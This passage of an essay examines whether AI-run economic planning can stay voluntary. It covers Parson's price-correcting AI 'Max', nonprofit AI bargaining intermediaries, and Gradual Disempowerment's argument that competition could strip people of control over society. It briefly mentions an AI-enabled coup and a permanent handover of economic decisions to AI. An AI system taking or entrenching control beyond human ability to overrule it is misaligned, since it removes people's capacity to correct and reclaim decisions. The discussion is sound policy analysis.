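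People also leave good plans. Members of Israel's kibbutzim chose to live in communities that assigned their work and shared their income equally. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky shows that skilled and educated members were more likely to leave, since they could earn more elsewhere. The communities kept many of them partly by owning nearly everything in common, so anyone who left took very little. After a financial crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim gave up equal sharing. A plan that takes from some members to help others may have to make leaving expensive, which makes staying less voluntary.

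Pollution is a stronger argument for compulsion. The owner of a factory that fills a town with smoke will leave any voluntary plan that charges for the damage, and the neighbours will keep breathing the smoke. Voluntary plans therefore work best when people who leave bear most of the consequences of their decisions.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the parties choose the owner jointly, so the model does not justify forced centralisation. Suppose central ownership would raise a café business's total earnings from £100,000 to £120,000 but cut a manager's share from £30,000 to £20,000. Headquarters could pay her £15,000 to agree, and everyone would gain. If headquarters could seize her café, it would not have to pay her. It might seize the café even if total earnings would fall to £90,000, as long as it could keep them all.

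### Rulers who hear only good news

A government that imposes a plan might try to use AI to find out what people think of it. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). This differs from a common belief, which the paper also describes, that China has an advantage in AI because it has over a billion citizens and few limits on watching them. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee has called data the new oil and China the new OPEC.

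Rulers might try to use AI to learn whether people like their policies without risking open debate or elections, but the AI learns from what people say and do under that government. In a democracy, a racial group that finds a hiring program biased against it can protest and may get the program changed. Farrell and colleagues think that autocracies are likely to have at least as much bias but that their leaders are less likely to notice it.

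Suppose a planner uses a program that measures shortages by counting online complaints. One town posts 1,000 complaints about bread in a month, and the police arrest some of the people who wrote them. The next month there are only 100 complaints. The program registers a smaller shortage, so the planner sends some of the town's flour elsewhere. Having the program read every message in the country would not correct this mistake, because people afraid of arrest have stopped writing down what they think.

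*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* models how such errors can build on one another. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but makes losing power worse for him. He then values loyalty over competence in his subordinates and makes more bad decisions. The paper mentions Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation as policies that better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop.

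Advanced AI could weaken this cycle if a dictator's AI advisers were loyal and competent. A good adviser would notice that the complaints had stopped just after the arrests. It could also look at evidence that is harder to suppress, such as the length of bread queues or the weight of schoolchildren. Rulers who want the truth may therefore get more of it than *Spirals of Delusion* implies. But footage of a bread queue doesn't show what people would rather have had, and people who have no alternative can't reveal it by going elsewhere.

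### An AI that adjusts prices

A plan can be compulsory without giving people many orders. *Max* compares three versions of an AI that runs the economy, also called Max. In all of them, people still decide what to consume. The first version tells every firm what inputs it will receive and what to produce. Parson rejects it because managers would still pursue their own interests and because it would be the most coercive version, possibly even assigning people to jobs. The second sets every price and lets firms decide how to respond, but the government would have to suppress black markets.

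Parson prefers the third version, which starts from the prices that buyers and sellers agree on and corrects them. Suppose a loaf sells for £2, but smoke from the oven does 20p of harm to the neighbours. Max adds 20p to the price. Bread from a cleaner oven still costs £2, which gives customers a reason to switch and the baker a reason to replace her oven. If a product helps other people, as a vaccine does, Max makes it cheaper. Economists call such charges and subsidies Pigovian, after Arthur Pigou. Max would also take away monopolies' extra profits, but would leave workers and employers to negotiate wages.

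This is closer to regulation than to central planning, because firms and customers still decide what gets made. Parson says it looks like a comprehensive regulator. But it is still compulsory, because Max must have sole authority over every sale it covers. If the baker could sell her smoky loaf for £2 outside the system, customers would buy it there and the charge would achieve nothing.

Hayek objected less to taxes than to orders, because a tax can be a general rule that people know in advance and can plan around. Max could take away that ability by setting a separate charge for every purchase. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £5 for a cake, the baker would accept £2, and they agree on £3. Max could take £1 from the buyer and 50p from the baker, and they would still trade. This would raise money without discouraging any sales, whereas ordinary taxes prevent some. Max could also charge poor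 people less and pay poor sellers more.

To do this, it would have to know the most that each person would pay for each thing. Parson thinks people would have hardly any privacy from it. He also describes how its job might expand, beginning with a tax on firms that make their workers miserable, which many people would support. Someone might then want it to tax people who are grumpy, have secret vices or belong to an unpopular religion. A government could also punish its critics by doubling the price they pay for food, so it would have little need to arrest them.

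Parson suggests that Max should explain its decisions and that people should be able to appeal to an independent body and get compensation. Each person could also have a private AI assistant that had detailed information about them but shared only what Max needed to set prices. These protections would do little unless the government respected the courts.

Small groups could choose to try Max first. Parson suggests religious communities, social experimenters or isolated places that trade mostly among themselves. These groups would need charges at their border, or members would buy smoky loaves from the next town. He doubts that a whole country would adopt Max without a severe crisis. Alternatively, a few private companies might come to plan much of the economy with AI, and a government might then take over their systems. People who had joined as customers might then be unable to leave. An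 AI-enabled coup could have the same result.

### Services that bargain for their members

Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman want to correct markets without giving the state such powers. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, they propose AI systems that bargain for groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they help those consumers. People would join by choice, and several audited nonprofit intermediaries would compete in each market.

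Their example is car repair, where customers often can't tell whether a garage has done good work. The intermediary interviews car owners and finds, say, 500 with the same model who care more about reliability than looks. It then asks garages to bid for the whole group. A confident garage might accept £150 for a car that breaks down within six months and £400 for one that doesn't. A more cautious garage might ask for £250 and £300. The intermediary chooses between the garages based on their bids and past results, then checks how the cars are running. It can also lend the garages money until the final payments are due.

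Some industries already pay for results. Airlines, for example, have maintenance contracts in which payment depends on whether the aircraft can fly on schedule. Klingefjord and Edelman think that such contracts are rare elsewhere because measuring results is expensive, and that AI could make it cheap. They doubt that a personal AI agent could get such terms on its own, because Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each.

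They planned to test the idea on 200 people in the summer of 2025. An intermediary would match the participants with social events and outings and pay the organisers. In August, the Meaning Alignment Institute was looking for people to test a social app for this research.

The Cosmos Institute objects that the AI would have to turn each person's idea of a good life into something it could measure, and that most people would never look at how it did so. It doubts that choosing between "rival theories of their own good" would be better than choosing between products. But people already rely on doctors and teachers whose methods they cannot judge. Members could leave an intermediary just as they can change a doctor who isn't helping. Being able to leave works well when people see the results soon, as with a car repair that fails within six months, but less well for a school whose effects take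 twenty years to appear.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the original proposal, is that a gym whose income depends on its members' health will lose money when they stay at home, however good the gym is. Suppliers might then avoid the people who most need help, unless the intermediary paid more for harder cases.

An intermediary has no power over people who don't join, so it can't charge a factory for smoke that drifts over the town. Max can, but a person it treats badly has nowhere else to go. A country could use both approaches, with a published pollution tax for every factory and competing intermediaries for things like car repair. It then wouldn't need a single plan or a single measure of everyone's welfare.

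But the competition might not last. An intermediary with more members can get better terms, which attract more members. If one intermediary came to represent nearly all drivers, a garage it dropped would have almost no customers, and a driver who left would pay much more for repairs. The intermediary's owners would then have much of a planner's power, even though everyone had joined freely.

### When joining stops being a choice

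Competition can also push people into a system they would rather avoid. Suppose each of 100 bakers values running her own shop at £10,000 a year. If only one baker lets an AI run her shop, she earns £15,000 more, a net gain of £5,000. If she refuses when all the others have adopted it, she loses £20,000. Each baker therefore adopts it, whatever the others do. Competition then passes the savings on to customers as cheaper bread, and profits return to their old level. Each baker ends up £10,000 a year worse off because she no longer runs her own shop.

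*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that choices like these could end with people losing control of society without a coup or a rebellion by AI. Firms, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and support. As AI replaces people in each role, that reason weakens, much as in the intelligence curse. The paper adds that losses of control in one area can cause losses in another. For example, companies that earn more by using AI can pay for more lobbying and get laws that let them use it further. People may see what is happening, but any firm or country that holds back risks falling behind.

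People have stopped harmful competition before. Many countries banned child labour, and because the ban applied to every factory, no owner lost business to a rival by obeying it. A law that required a person to approve certain decisions could protect the bakers in the same way, although their customers would pay more. People sometimes need a compulsory rule to keep a choice they would otherwise lose through competition. Countries find it harder to agree on such rules when they regard each other as rivals, and harder still if companies that depend on AI have most of the influence over legislation.

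Hayek would say nobody has coerced the bakers, because they are responding to cheaper bread and not to threats. Hale would ask what happens to a baker who refuses. If she can sell her shop and find other decent work, she has lost something she valued to competition, as many hand weavers did, but she still has a choice. If AI does the other jobs too and she has no other income, she has to accept whatever terms the AI company offers. If there is only one such company, even Hayek would call its demands coercion, because it is in the same position as the owner of the last spring.

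A choice can also become less voluntary over time. A baker who starts using an AI manager can cancel in the first month and spend only an afternoon finding her old order book. Ten years later, she has no records of her own, her suppliers deal only with other AI systems, and the assistant who knew how to plan a week's baking has retired. Nobody has threatened her, but she may have to close if she cancels.

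Governments and firms can make it easier to leave a plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, without endorsing them, laws that let people take their data elsewhere and trusts that manage data on people's behalf. The baker could also practice by running her shop without the AI for one week a year. If the week went badly, she would know she was losing the ability to leave and would still have time to recover it.

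A bakery owner can choose an AI that sets everyone's shifts, but her employees may have had no choice, and they can refuse only by finding another job. If every bakery in town uses the same system, they can't avoid it by moving to another bakery, so it may be voluntary only for the owners.

### Handing over decisions for good

A person who lets an AI drive her car has handed over one task and can take back the wheel. But an economy consists largely of tasks, such as approving loans, ordering flour and hiring staff. If AI systems did all of these, they would decide much of what a country produced, even if nobody had asked them to govern it. People's control would then depend on whether they could still overrule the systems and take the work back.

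Permanently handing AI power over the economy would differ from choosing a plan that people can later reverse, even if every adult voted for it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the thing that justifies letting him choose. A generation that made the handover would also be choosing for its children, who would have no way to leave.
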